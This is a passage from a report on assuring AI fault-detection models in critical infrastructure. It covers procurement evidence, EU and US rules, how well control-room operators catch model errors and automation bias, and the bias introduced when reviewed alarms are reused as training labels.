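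All of this guidance is voluntary and, according to its disclaimer, creates no policies or requirements and overrides no existing legal duties. It sets no pass mark for a model, so a manager who follows every recommendation may still have to decide alone how many missed faults are too many. The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards are aimed mainly at office IT.

### What a buyer can demand

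*AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, a December 2026 paper from techUK, the UK technology industry's trade body, states that most infrastructure organisations buy AI instead of building it, so many managers will never have access to the training data. techUK therefore treats the purchase as a valuable checkpoint. The buyer has the most influence before signing, when it can still make payment depend on evidence.

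Buyers don't seem to use this influence well. In March 2026, techUK held a half-day workshop for vendors, procurement staff, lawyers and risk managers from several sectors. According to techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline*, vendors' disclosures were largely inadequate. Buyers rarely asked for model cards (short documents describing a model's purpose, data and test results), mainly because few procurement staff could interpret them. Vendors also regularly activated AI inside products already under contract, sometimes without the buyer's knowledge, so that no manager could approve it. These findings are impressions from a single meeting rather than results from a survey of utilities.

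CETaS (2024), a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, described the same imbalance in UK national security, where government bodies often understood the systems they planned to use less well than the suppliers did. It said suppliers needed stronger incentives to be open. One remedy is a "system card", a single document that collects the evidence that a system is trustworthy, but the Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* acknowledges that suppliers may be reluctant to share everything relevant.

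CISA and its partners advise infrastructure operators to include several requirements in the contract. The vendor should give explicit details of the AI features and list the software components, including where the models are hosted. It should also warn the operator if it discovers that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The operator should control when AI features are on or off, and ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection, which matters for a pumping station that has to keep running when its connection fails.

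Labels and results for each type of fault are missing from that list. A utility that wants to judge the vendor's accuracy figures should also ask for:

- the written definition of a fault and the instructions that labellers followed
- the number of separate breakdowns in the test, with the equipment, sites and dates
- who labelled them, how often two people labelled the same case, and how often they disagreed
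- how many faults have a confirmed root cause, and who confirmed it
- missed faults and false alarms for each site and operating condition.

If the vendor allows it, the utility's engineer can also relabel a random sample. The utility should draw the sample, since a vendor would be tempted to pick clean cases. If the engineer checks 100 windows and finds no wrong labels, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 3% on the share of wrong labels, provided the engineer can recognise a mistake. Because faults are rare, the engineer should draw a separate sample from the windows labelled "fault".

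A vendor may refuse to share its data for commercial reasons or because other customers own it. The utility can still test the product by having the vendor install the model on a computer that the utility controls, then running its own recordings through it. The vendor doesn't receive the recordings or the labels, so it can't adjust the product to them. The utility should ask for the model's scores as well as its alarms, because the scores show how recall and false alarms would change with another threshold. This site test is often more informative than the vendor's own figures because it uses the pumps that the model will monitor. However, it usually includes few faults, and even if the model catches all of a dozen breakdowns, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 22%.

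Several utilities could pool their results. techUK argues that reusable evidence would cut costs for buyers and suppliers, though its members include companies that sell AI and have their own interest in reusing evidence. Pooling could also strengthen the statistics for rare faults. If ten utilities each tested the same version on 12 breakdowns and it missed none, the upper bound on its miss rate would fall to 2.5%. This holds only if their pumps and sensors are similar enough for one miss rate to describe them all. Security test results should carry over between sites more easily than recall figures.

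The approval should name the exact version tested, because a software update can replace the model overnight. The contract should require the vendor to give notice of updates and let the utility repeat its stored test before installing them. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* (2026) reports that participants in a NIST workshop on AI in general also saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities.

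A small utility may lack the bargaining power to get any of this, as Stewart and colleagues found with requests to change a product. Specialist auditors haven't settled what to ask for either. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that a new UK consortium will spend part of its first year working out what data and information they need from clients. A utility that can't get records or a site test can still buy the product but use it only to supplement its existing checks.

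### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of these requests into legal duties. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. A safety component protects people, property or the infrastructure itself. A model that stops a pump before a pipe bursts could qualify, while one that only helps plan next month's maintenance probably wouldn't. The Act's introductory text excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, so many attack detectors may not count as high-risk under this category.

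Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the vendor, to manage how it collects, labels and cleans its data. The training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. They must also reflect the setting where customers will use the system, as far as that purpose requires. A vendor that tested only on new pumps would struggle to justify selling the model for old ones. The Act does not set a maximum rate of wrong labels or a minimum number of fault examples.

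Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, interpreting and overriding its output, and stopping it safely. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A stop button and a trained operator could formally meet many of these duties, but they don't prove that the operator will notice a wrong output in time.

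The Act requires the provider to document its labelling procedures for the authorities, but the buyer receives instructions for use, which cover accuracy and include information about the data only where appropriate. The provider also carries out the conformity assessment for this category of infrastructure system without an outside body. A utility that wants to see the labels still has to negotiate for them.

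These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date for this category to 2 December 2027. Until then, a European utility has to get equivalent evidence through its contract or under other safety law.

### The NIST profile and a bank regulator's framework

In the US, NIST is developing a profile to help infrastructure operators apply its *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide from 2023 that NIST is also revising. In their concept note of April 2026, Sheh and Stanley write that the profile will support rigorous testing and validation, and address explainability and fail-safe operation. It should also help operators communicate their requirements to developers and suppliers, which is the help a small utility needs most. NIST's *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*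 (2026) invites operators and suppliers to join a community that will comment on the work. The profile had made little visible progress by the autumn of 2026. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified on 30 September 2026, still listed it as a concept note, so managers can't yet use it as a checklist.

Regulators that already inspect an industry can ask for evidence without waiting for a general AI standard. One example is banking, which the US government counts as critical infrastructure. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, has written a framework for examiners evaluating banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including in payments and fraud detection. The framework covers the permitted purpose of each system, testing, vendor risk and performance monitoring. It also covers controls that put a human in the loop or "on the loop" (in a supervisory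 role), and independent challenge, meaning critical review by people who did not build the system and can object to it.

A pumping station could adopt independent challenge at little cost by having an engineer from another station argue against the approval before the manager signs it. Statistical testing transfers less well, because a large bank can test a fraud detector on many more confirmed frauds than a utility has breakdowns. A bank also has to answer an examiner's questions, which gives it a reason to insist on answers from its vendor. The UK may develop similar oversight for other services. techUK argues that existing sector regulators should oversee AI in infrastructure, and wants the government to work through them to develop criteria for when AI-supported decisions need extra safeguards. It also asks the government to map where infrastructure organisations use AI and who is responsible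 for it, since a regulator can't examine the approval of a system it doesn't know exists.

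## Operators' review of live outputs

After the manager approves the pump model, a control-room operator receives its flags and decides how to respond to each. Official guidance and the EU AI Act both rely on the operator to catch the model's mistakes. Whether the operator can catch them depends on what the screen shows, what other evidence is available, and how much time is left.

### One alert at a pumping station

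At 14:20, debris partly jams a pump's impeller, so the motor current rises and the flow falls. The model works on one-hour windows and scores this one at 15:00, 40 minutes after the jam. The tank that the pump fills held 90 minutes' supply at 14:20, so the operator then has 50 minutes before the district runs out of water.

An operator's screen might show a pump's number, a fault score of 0.9, motor current as the top-ranked input, and a recommendation to switch to the spare pump. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a similar panel in a simulated chemical plant. Before the alarm goes off, the panel gives the root cause of the predicted failure and a shortened procedure. Operators who agree with the suggestion acknowledge it and follow the steps themselves.

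The software computes the ranking on the pump screen from the same readings that triggered the alarm, so the ranking cannot independently confirm the alarm. If the current sensor is defective, both will be wrong. The station's electricity meter is independent of that sensor and would show normal consumption if only the sensor had failed. The operator can also check whether the tank level is falling. The nearest technician is 35 minutes away and could arrive before the tank is empty, but would have little time to repair anything.

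If nobody responds and every action needs approval, the jammed pump keeps running and the tank is empty at 15:50. The utility could have the software alert the shift supervisor after five minutes and start the spare pump at 15:20 if there is still no answer. Starting a spare unnecessarily wastes some electricity, but the operator can easily reverse it. Stopping the only working pump because of a false alarm could cut off the supply, so the software should not stop it without permission.

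Power-grid operators often have more time and better ways to check. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes how a dispatcher would handle an overloaded line with AI support. The dispatcher receives a recommended action with its predicted effect and the model's confidence. They can accept it, ask for more information, or simulate alternatives with a power-flow calculation, which works out how electricity would move through the network after the change. This is a stronger check than an explanation because it relies on the physics of the grid instead of the model's own reasoning, although wrong network data could make both wrong.

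The GridOptions tool already gives this kind of advice in a working control room, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes it as one of the first AI tools to do so. The tool offers operators several plans for preventing overloads within the next 24 hours, and they keep full control over which to use. Having several plans gives operators a reason to compare them, rather than just accept or reject a single recommendation.

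### Advice and automatic control

Under automatic control, the operator no longer approves each action and must notice when one is wrong or missing. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) compared two levels of automation in simulated air traffic control, where 204 students had to keep aircraft from passing too close to one another. For half the students, the software resolved conflicts itself. For the others, it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether to act. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts.

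The students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that it missed, but the share resolved did not differ significantly between the groups. They also intervened less often when there was no conflict than the students with the highlighting version did. A 12-second delay could matter a great deal for two aircraft, although it hardly matters for a tank with 50 minutes of water.

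Companies seem cautious about automatic control. According to the Finnish trade outlet ETN, Timo Lindfors, who heads the network business at the IT company Advania, knew of no Finnish OT site where AI changes the network without human approval. He expects AI to start with tightly limited tasks, and wants it to present a plan for undoing each change before making it. This is one vendor's impression, and it concerns communication networks, where engineers can often restore the old settings but would have no way to undo physical damage, such as that to a pump that has run dry.

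### Faults that the model misses

An operator can reject a false alarm, but a missed fault produces no alarm to review. The operator has to notice it from other evidence, and the chance of that determines how much protection the second check provides:

joint miss rate = model's miss rate × operator's miss rate when the model has missed

Suppose the utility has replaced its first pump model with one that misses 10% of faults, or 20 of the 200 faulty windows. If operators miss 20% of the faults that this model misses, four windows go undetected and the joint miss rate is 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%. If they trust the model when it raises no alarm and miss 80% of those faults, 16 windows go undetected and the joint miss rate is 0.10 × 0.80, or 8%.

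A common mistake is to use the operator's ordinary miss rate in this formula. An operator who misses 20% of all faults when working alone may miss far more of the 20 faults that the model missed, because of automation bias and because some faults are hard for anyone to see. If a failing bearing barely changes the vibration, and the operator and the model depend on the same vibration sensor, both will probably miss it. Suppose operators working without a model would miss half of these 20. The joint miss rate is then at least 5%, even without automation bias.

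Research on complacency supports the first reason. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an earlier experiment that varied the automation's reliability. People detected more of its failures when it failed more often, but even then they detected fewer errors than people doing the task by hand. A better model can therefore lower the first number in the formula while raising the second.

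### How many alarms are real

The new model has 90% recall and wrongly flags 2% of normal windows. Over the 10,000 windows, it raises:

- 0.90 × 200 = 180 true alarms
- 0.02 × 9,800 = 196 false alarms.

Of the 376 alarms, 48% are real, up from 25% with the first model. But an operator who checks an alarm still finds nothing wrong slightly more than half the time.

For one pump, 376 alarms in 10,000 hours is about one every 27 hours. An operator who watches 50 such pumps would get nearly two an hour, or about 23 in a 12-hour shift. At ten minutes each, checking them would take almost four hours.

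The 48% precision may also overstate how often an alert is real. The 200 faulty windows could come from a dozen breakdowns, and an operator who already knows about a breakdown learns nothing from a twentieth alarm about it. If the software combines all the alarms from each breakdown into one alert, there are 12 real alerts. If the 196 false alarms are all isolated hours, only 12 of 208 alerts, or about 6%, are real. If the false alarms come in runs of four hours and each run becomes one alert, the share is about 20%. A utility should therefore ask for precision per alert as well as per hour, because the operator has to judge each alert.

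False alarms do more than waste time. Operators who keep finding healthy pumps may start to dismiss alarms without checking, and some of those will be real. Including these dismissals gives the share of faults on which nobody acts:

unhandled faults = joint miss rate + (model's recall × share of real alarms dismissed)

The table compares four invented cases. In the last one, operators work without a model and miss 20% of faults.

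| Faults missed by the model that operators also miss | Real alarms dismissed | Unhandled faults |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 6.5% |
| 80% | 5% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 15% | 21.5% |
| No model | No model | 20% |

In the third case, the utility handles slightly fewer faults than before it bought the model, even though the model has 90% recall. Lowering the alarm threshold may not help. Suppose this raises recall to 95% and the false-alarm rate to 5%, so that only 28% of alarms are real. If operators respond by dismissing 15% of real alarms instead of 5%, they act on about 81% of faults through alarms, down from 85.5%.

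How quickly people lose trust in an alarm has to be measured. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, studied a decision aid that advised participants which way to steer a simulated ship to avoid a collision. On harder problems, the aid made more errors, and participants trusted it less and followed its advice less often, although the researchers had expected them to depend on it more. The aid was for steering, so this is only indirect evidence about alarms, but it suggests that people respond to mistakes they can see.

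### An alarm flood in a simulated plant

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) provide the best control-room comparison in *Managing the unexpected*. They recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analysed results from 87. Chemical plants fall outside this report's definition of infrastructure, but their control rooms have similar alarms, procedures and displays.

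The first group worked with an ordinary alarm list. The second had a system that filtered and prioritised alarms. The third had the same system plus procedures on the screen instead of on paper, and the fourth also had AI support that detected faults early and suggested a short procedure. Because each group had everything the previous one had, comparing each group with the one before it isolates the effect of a single addition.

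Each participant faced three faults. In the two simpler ones, which affected a tank's pressure, the group with AI support reacted sooner and restored the pressure faster than the group without it. In the third, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating. AI support made no significant difference to the error rate in this case. The group with AI support acknowledged more alarms, but did not necessarily understand them.

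Prioritising the alarms did seem to help in the flood, where the group with prioritised alarms had a significantly lower error rate than the group with the ordinary list. However, Amazu and colleagues ran 31 statistical tests for that comparison, and one or two would probably come out significant by chance, so other researchers need to repeat the result. If it holds, a utility with limited money might do better to reduce its alarm load before buying a system that gives advice. None of the three scenarios was designed to give operators wrong advice, so the experiment also leaves out an important case.

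Few published trials seem to count operators' errors with and without AI in power, nuclear and rail control rooms. CORDIS, the EU's research database, describes a project that demonstrated AI recommendations in simulated power grids, railways and air traffic. Such a demonstration can show that the software works in each setting, but a utility also needs to know whether operators make fewer mistakes with it.

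### Fatigue and lost skill

It is hard to keep watching for rare failures. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on automation in aviation and elsewhere, reports that people can't maintain effective attention for hours. It also reports that operators tend to underestimate the chance of an error when a system almost never fails.

Griffiths and colleagues measured this more directly by pausing the air traffic task every three minutes and asking participants to rate their workload and fatigue from 1 to 10. When a participant's workload was one point above their own average, the odds that they would resolve a conflict the software had missed were 1.75 times lower. With one extra point of fatigue, the odds were 1.4 times lower. The effect of fatigue may be less dependable than it appears, because rising fatigue made some participants faster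 in the researchers' earlier study with the more automated version, a result that did not recur.

The students also knew the software was imperfect and saw it fail about every 15 minutes. A pump operator may go months between faults that the software misses, which probably makes those faults harder to notice. In principle, a control room could give a tired operator fewer pumps to watch. In *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026) reviewed work on manufacturing and found no publicly documented and validated system that uses live measurements of workers' fatigue to reassign tasks and also considers workers' feedback. Shortening shifts at the screen and adding a second person at night are simpler than building such a system.

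Operators can also lose the ability to run the plant themselves. An operator who used to set pump speeds every day may set them only twice a year once software takes over, and then have to do it during an emergency. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* lists loss of skill among the known problems of highly automated work, along with reduced attention and a weaker grasp of the situation. Its experiment was about measuring vigilance, so it doesn't indicate how fast skill declines. The utility can find out by timing its operators on a manual start-up before the model enters service and again every six months. The shifts run without the model to test the fallback would also give operators practice.

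### How often people accept wrong output

Findings on automation bias vary with the people and the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks where they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks from their own work. Three studies with experts and realistic tasks also found bias, but their evidence was much weaker.

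In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists showed automation bias in its purest form in about 7% of cases, though AI support improved their performance overall. They were often reluctant to accept a suggestion that contradicted their first assessment, even when the suggestion was correct. Time pressure appeared to make automation bias more severe, which is a concern for an operator with 23 alarms to check.

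*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. If a pump operator can accept a recommendation with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the screen encourages acceptance. The utility could require a short reason for either choice.

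Training may reduce the bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less susceptible. The researchers suggest training in decision-making, and in AI specifically, as a way to lower the risk. But people at a military academy also differ from the public in how they were selected, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap was due to training.

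### People and AI compared with either alone

The largest reviews combine experiments from many fields, few of them closely related to infrastructure. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed more than 100 experiments. People working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, with a Hedges' *g* of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' *g* is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, so if that standard deviation were 10 points, the loss would be 2.3 points. The losses were in decision-making tasks. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better.

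*AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, covers the same question for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but again worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that tested the AI by itself, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. The agreement with the 2024 result is still notable because the two reviews share almost no studies.

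The better of the two is a demanding comparison because researchers identify it after the experiment, whereas a utility has to choose an arrangement in advance. Picking the higher of two measured averages also favours whichever benefited from chance. An average score is also a poor measure of performance in rare disasters, so a manager might accept slightly more unnecessary checks in return for having someone who can notice that a flooded station is sending meaningless readings.

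Even so, these results challenge the assumption that adding a person must make a system safer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green argued that people are largely unable to do what oversight policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty systems. He wanted agencies to provide evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before relying on it. He was writing about government decisions, but a utility could apply the same test to its control room.

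### Whether explanations help operators choose

A useful explanation would lead operators to accept more correct advice and reject more wrong advice. If they just accept more advice, right or wrong, their results will still improve if the advice is usually right, and the explanation will appear to have worked.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, and gave them advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw a written explanation. Independently of that, half saw the two assessments behind the advice, one based on the photographs and the other on the car's specifications. This design separated the effect of the explanation from the effect of seeing the assessments.

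| Additional information | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| No separate assessments | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate assessments | 74.7% | 35.8% |

The explanations significantly increased acceptance of correct advice. Rejection of wrong advice fell slightly, but the change could have been due to chance. Because three quarters of the advice was correct, participants made about 3 percentage points more correct decisions with explanations. Even the group with both kinds of information was right 66.9% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by always following the advice.

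When the two separate assessments agreed, showing them made participants significantly worse at rejecting wrong advice. They rejected 25% of it, compared with 37.5% when they could not see the agreement. When the assessments disagreed, seeing them changed almost nothing. The researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement had no bearing on whether the advice was correct. In a pumping station, agreement between two separate sensors is often good evidence, but an operator may give it just as much weight when both sensors share a faulty power supply.

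The benefit also depends on how often the system is right. If pump operators changed their behaviour by the same amounts, and 48% of alarms were real, explanations would improve their decisions by 0.48 × 4.7 − 0.52 × 2.3, or about 1 percentage point. Separate assessments would worsen their decisions by about 0.8 points. These figures are rough, because operators would probably react differently to a system that is wrong about half the time.

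Accepting more fault warnings is not always harmful, since a missed fault usually does more harm than an unnecessary check. Explanations are more dangerous when they accompany a "normal" output. If the screen lists steady vibration and pressure as reasons why the pump is healthy, an operator who had noticed an odd flow reading may decide not to investigate it.

In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a medical experiment, people given wrong AI advice were 6.2% less accurate when it came with a written explanation than when it came with a map highlighting parts of the image. A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer sound reasoned, which is a good reason to test generated text on operators before adding it to an alarm.

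Explaining a system in advance may work better. In the ship experiments, Pharmer and colleagues told participants beforehand that the aid considered safety, efficiency and the rules for passing other ships. These participants followed the aid more and steered more safely than those in an earlier study without this explanation. Showing the aid's confidence beside each recommendation brought no benefit. The aid was right in 28 of 32 cases that required a turn, so people who followed it more would have done better even without learning when it was wrong.

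*AutoAnalysis* links explanations to larger improvements over people working alone. Accepting mostly correct advice more often would also produce larger improvements, and the researchers caution that such comparisons between studies do not establish a cause.

Air traffic controllers provide a more encouraging example. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), they watched two software agents direct simulated traffic, with a display showing which aircraft each agent took into account. One agent treated a faster aircraft as likely to catch up with the one ahead. The controllers noticed that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing", and concluded that the agent was too cautious. They could do this because the display gave them a claim about the traffic that they could check. The sessions were held to evaluate the design, without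 live traffic or a comparison group.

The right amount of detail also depends on what the operator is doing. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a display that lets controllers replay an agent's decisions step by step. Its developers consider the replay essential for validation but expect it to burden controllers unnecessarily during routine work. For the pump operator, a single line such as "motor current 30% above normal for this load since 14:20" may be more useful than a ranking of eight inputs, because the operator can check it against the electricity meter.

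### When a person adds independent information

Radiology offers good evidence for human review. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared AI services with radiologists who could see the AI's results. Both looked for bleeding inside the skull on the same brain scans. The AI missed 45 cases and raised 293 false alarms, while the radiologists missed 12 cases and raised four false alarms.

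These figures limit the second number in the joint miss-rate formula. The radiologists missed 12 bleeds and the AI missed 45, so the radiologists missed at most 12 of 45, or 27%, of the bleeds that the AI had missed. They clearly didn't just assume that a scan was clear when the AI hadn't flagged it. The comparison doesn't include radiologists working without AI, so it supports having a person check the AI but can't show whether the AI helped the person.

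*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of children with a brittle-bone condition, found 86 cases in which most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI. The radiologists were right in 76 of them, including 52 fractures that the AI had missed. A majority of several specialists is a stronger check than one operator on a night shift. The radiologists also agreed with one another more when they used the AI, which could mean that it helped them or that they had begun to make the same mistakes.

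Radiologists look at the scan itself, so they can find a bleed that the software did not mark, and they have years of practice at reading scans unaided. A pump operator may lack these advantages. An operator who sees only the model's score and ranking has no source of information comparable to the scan. The utility can provide one by displaying readings that the model doesn't use, such as the electricity meter and the tank level, and by continuing scheduled inspections regardless of the alarms. A technician who listens to a pump during an inspection may hear a worn bearing that the model missed because the vibration sensor had come loose.

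The operator's judgement also has to be separate from the model's. Operators can enter a first opinion before they see the recommendation, as labellers can, but this suits a costly shutdown better than 23 routine alarms a shift. They can also divide the work with the model. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though this too is only an association. At the pumping station, the model could watch all 50 pumps for changes in vibration while the operator concentrates on what the sensors can't show, such as maintenance in progress or a burst main that explains the unusual flow.

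A utility can measure whether its operators provide an independent check by using a training simulator to replay faults that the model missed. Half of the operators see the usual screen, on which the model shows "normal", and the other half see the same readings without the model. Suppose the operators without the model miss 20% of these faults and the operators with it miss 60%. If the model misses 10% of all faults, the model and operators together miss 6% instead of 2%, and the difference is due to the display. The utility could remove the word "normal" from the screen and repeat the exercise with other operators to see whether they miss a smaller share of the faults.

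## Turning reviewed cases into new training data

When an operator checks an alarm, the developer can use the verdict as a label for the next version of the model, as the MTA does with its track inspectors' findings. This gives an organisation new labels from its own equipment at little extra cost. But the labels cover only the cases that somebody reviewed, and the model largely determines which cases get reviewed.

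### How software chooses cases for people

Software can look for predictions about which the model is unsure. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k), summed over the classes k

Here p(k) is the probability that the model assigns to class k. With two classes, H is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it rates both classes equally likely.

| Window | Probability of "fault" | Probability of "normal" | Entropy |
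|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.19 |

The software sends window A to an engineer but not window B. If B contains a failing bearing that the model missed, the engineer won't see the mistake because B's entropy is low. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is, not whether it is correct, and a model trained on wrong labels can repeat those errors with very low entropy.

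Comparing two models can expose some of these high-confidence errors. The developer trains the models differently, and the software picks the windows where their outputs differ. But two models trained on the same wrong labels will probably make the same mistakes.

Software can also look for inputs unlike the training data. *Smartphone-Based, Field-Deployed AI Inspection System for Power Distribution Infrastructure* describes such a check in a pilot at an electricity distributor in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Before assessing a pole, the software checks the picture's sharpness, lighting and camera angle. The developers trained the angle check partly on distorted pictures they had earlier rejected. If a picture is unsuitable, the system discards it, and the pole goes unassessed unless somebody takes a better one.

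Finally, a utility can send windows of data from critical equipment to an engineer regardless of the model's output. This can catch errors the model makes with high confidence, but only on that equipment.

In the training loop described in *General Hazard Detection* (2026), people label the uncertain or disputed examples, and the model's own answers become the labels for the rest. If the model is confident but wrong about an example, the error enters the training data and the next version learns to repeat it.

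### The R4VR framework on steel surfaces

The R4VR framework combines several of these rules. Julius Wiggerthale and Christoph Reich of Furtwangen University in Germany developed it for systems where mistakes are dangerous. The developer works through reliability, validation and verification, and the user then repeats the three steps in reverse order, hence the R, four Vs and R in the name. *Operationalizing the R4VR-Framework* (2025) applies it to a public set of photographs of steel surfaces, each showing either no defect or one of four types of defect.

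The researchers first simulated the labelling of a new dataset. They trained a model on 75 images, used it to suggest labels for further images, and retrained it after every 50. To collect 195 images in each of the five classes, or 975 in all, a person would have had to label about 460 by hand. As the model improved, the number labelled by hand fell from about 30 per batch to between 10 and 15. The corrections came from the dataset's existing labels, so the simulated operator never overlooked a wrong suggestion.

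The researchers then trained two different neural networks, which reached accuracies of about 85% and 88%. To measure uncertainty, they ran each network repeatedly with random parts switched off and recorded how much its answers varied. The software flagged an image if the two networks gave different answers or if either one's uncertainty exceeded a threshold near the top of the usual range for correct answers.

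These rules flagged 1,665 images, nearly a quarter of the test set, which had around 7,000 judging by the percentages in the paper. The researchers also examined attribution maps for the several thousand unflagged images and found only 67 where the networks had not focused on the defect.

Many of the flagged images were poorly lit, and about 34% had unusual exposure, compared with 2.4% of the others. The researchers retrained the networks with altered copies of the images, concentrating on difficult examples. This raised their accuracy to about 97% and 98%. The researchers also set brightness limits, and a person has to check the answer for any image outside them. In the final test, the combined accuracy was about 96%, and the warnings caught all but six of the errors. Two of the six were defective parts that would have passed inspection.

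The final test was not independent, because the researchers had already studied the same images to decide how to improve the networks. They also don't report how many images the finished system flags, and the six undetected errors mean little without that number. If the system still flags nearly a quarter, a line producing 10,000 images a day would send more than 2,000 to an inspector.

*Human in the Loop Visual Inspection for Safety Critical Systems* (Wiggerthale and Reich, 2025) had reported a month earlier that the warnings caught every error on a smaller dataset, where accuracy was 98.65%. If the final test used the 144 images from the validation step, there were only about two errors to catch.

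An infrastructure inspector could reuse the flagging rules, and the lighting result suggests checking flagged images for a common cause before retraining. Fixing the problem with better lamps may cost less than improving the model. The accuracy figures are less likely to apply to infrastructure, because drone pictures of power lines vary in distance, weather and background, and four in five images in the labelling exercise showed a defect, a far higher share than on a well-run network. The researchers did not test the system on a live production line or with working inspectors, and they acknowledge that it doesn't address long-term drift.

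### Why operator feedback suggests perfect recall

At the pumping station, operators inspect the 376 alarms and confirm 180 faults. Nobody checks the other 9,624 windows.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Normal | 196 | 9,604 | 9,800 |
| Total | 376 | 9,624 | 10,000 |

The feedback contains 180 faults, and the model flagged all of them, so its recall appears to be 100%. Its true recall is 90%, because it missed 20 of the 200 faults. Its recall would still appear to be 100% if it had missed 200 faults instead of 20. Precision doesn't have this problem, because the operators saw every alarm. It is 180 out of 376, or 48%, as before.

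The gap also affects training. If the developer labels every unchecked window "normal", the next model is trained on 20 wrong labels, all for faults that the current model misses. If the developer leaves the unchecked windows out, nearly half the new training data are faults, and the only healthy windows are those that caused a false alarm.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a medical study of heart conditions, uses the term "selective labels" for outcomes that people learn only if someone decides to look. Medical researchers have long studied a related problem called verification bias. Doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients they already suspect are ill, so its results don't reliably show how many cases they miss.

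*A Human-in-the-Loop Approach based on Explainability to Improve NTL Detection* (Coma-Puig and Carmona, 2020) describes the same problem at a Spanish utility that uses a model to detect non-technical losses (NTL), such as electricity theft. The model ranks customers, the company decides which ones to visit, and the results become labels for the next model. The labelled data overrepresent repeat offenders and underrepresent customers in regions the company had little commercial reason to visit. The researchers therefore don't fully trust a test on a random sample of the labelled customers.

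The researchers' solution is to have a specialist study the model's attributions and change the inputs when the model has learned a suspicious pattern. This may remove some of the bias, but it doesn't reveal whether unvisited customers are stealing electricity. Their test data also came from past visits.

### Checking windows without an alarm

To estimate how many faults the model misses, the utility has to inspect some of the windows the model didn't flag. A random sample of 1,000 of these 9,624 windows would contain about two of the 20 missed faults on average, with an 11% chance of containing none.

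If the engineer finds exactly two faulty windows among the 1,000 checked, the best estimate is 2 × 9,624/1,000, or about 19 hidden faults, which puts recall at about 90%. With so few cases, the 95% range is 3 to 66 hidden faults, or recall of 73% to 98%. That range assumes the faulty windows are independent, and it could be wider if they are not. At ten minutes per window, the check takes about 167 hours, compared with 63 hours for all 376 alarms.

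Weighted sampling uses those hours better. The software checks a larger share of the windows where a missed fault seems more likely, such as those just below the alarm threshold, and a smaller share of the rest. Each fault found then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

estimated hidden faults = sum, over the faults found, of 1 / probability that the software selected that window

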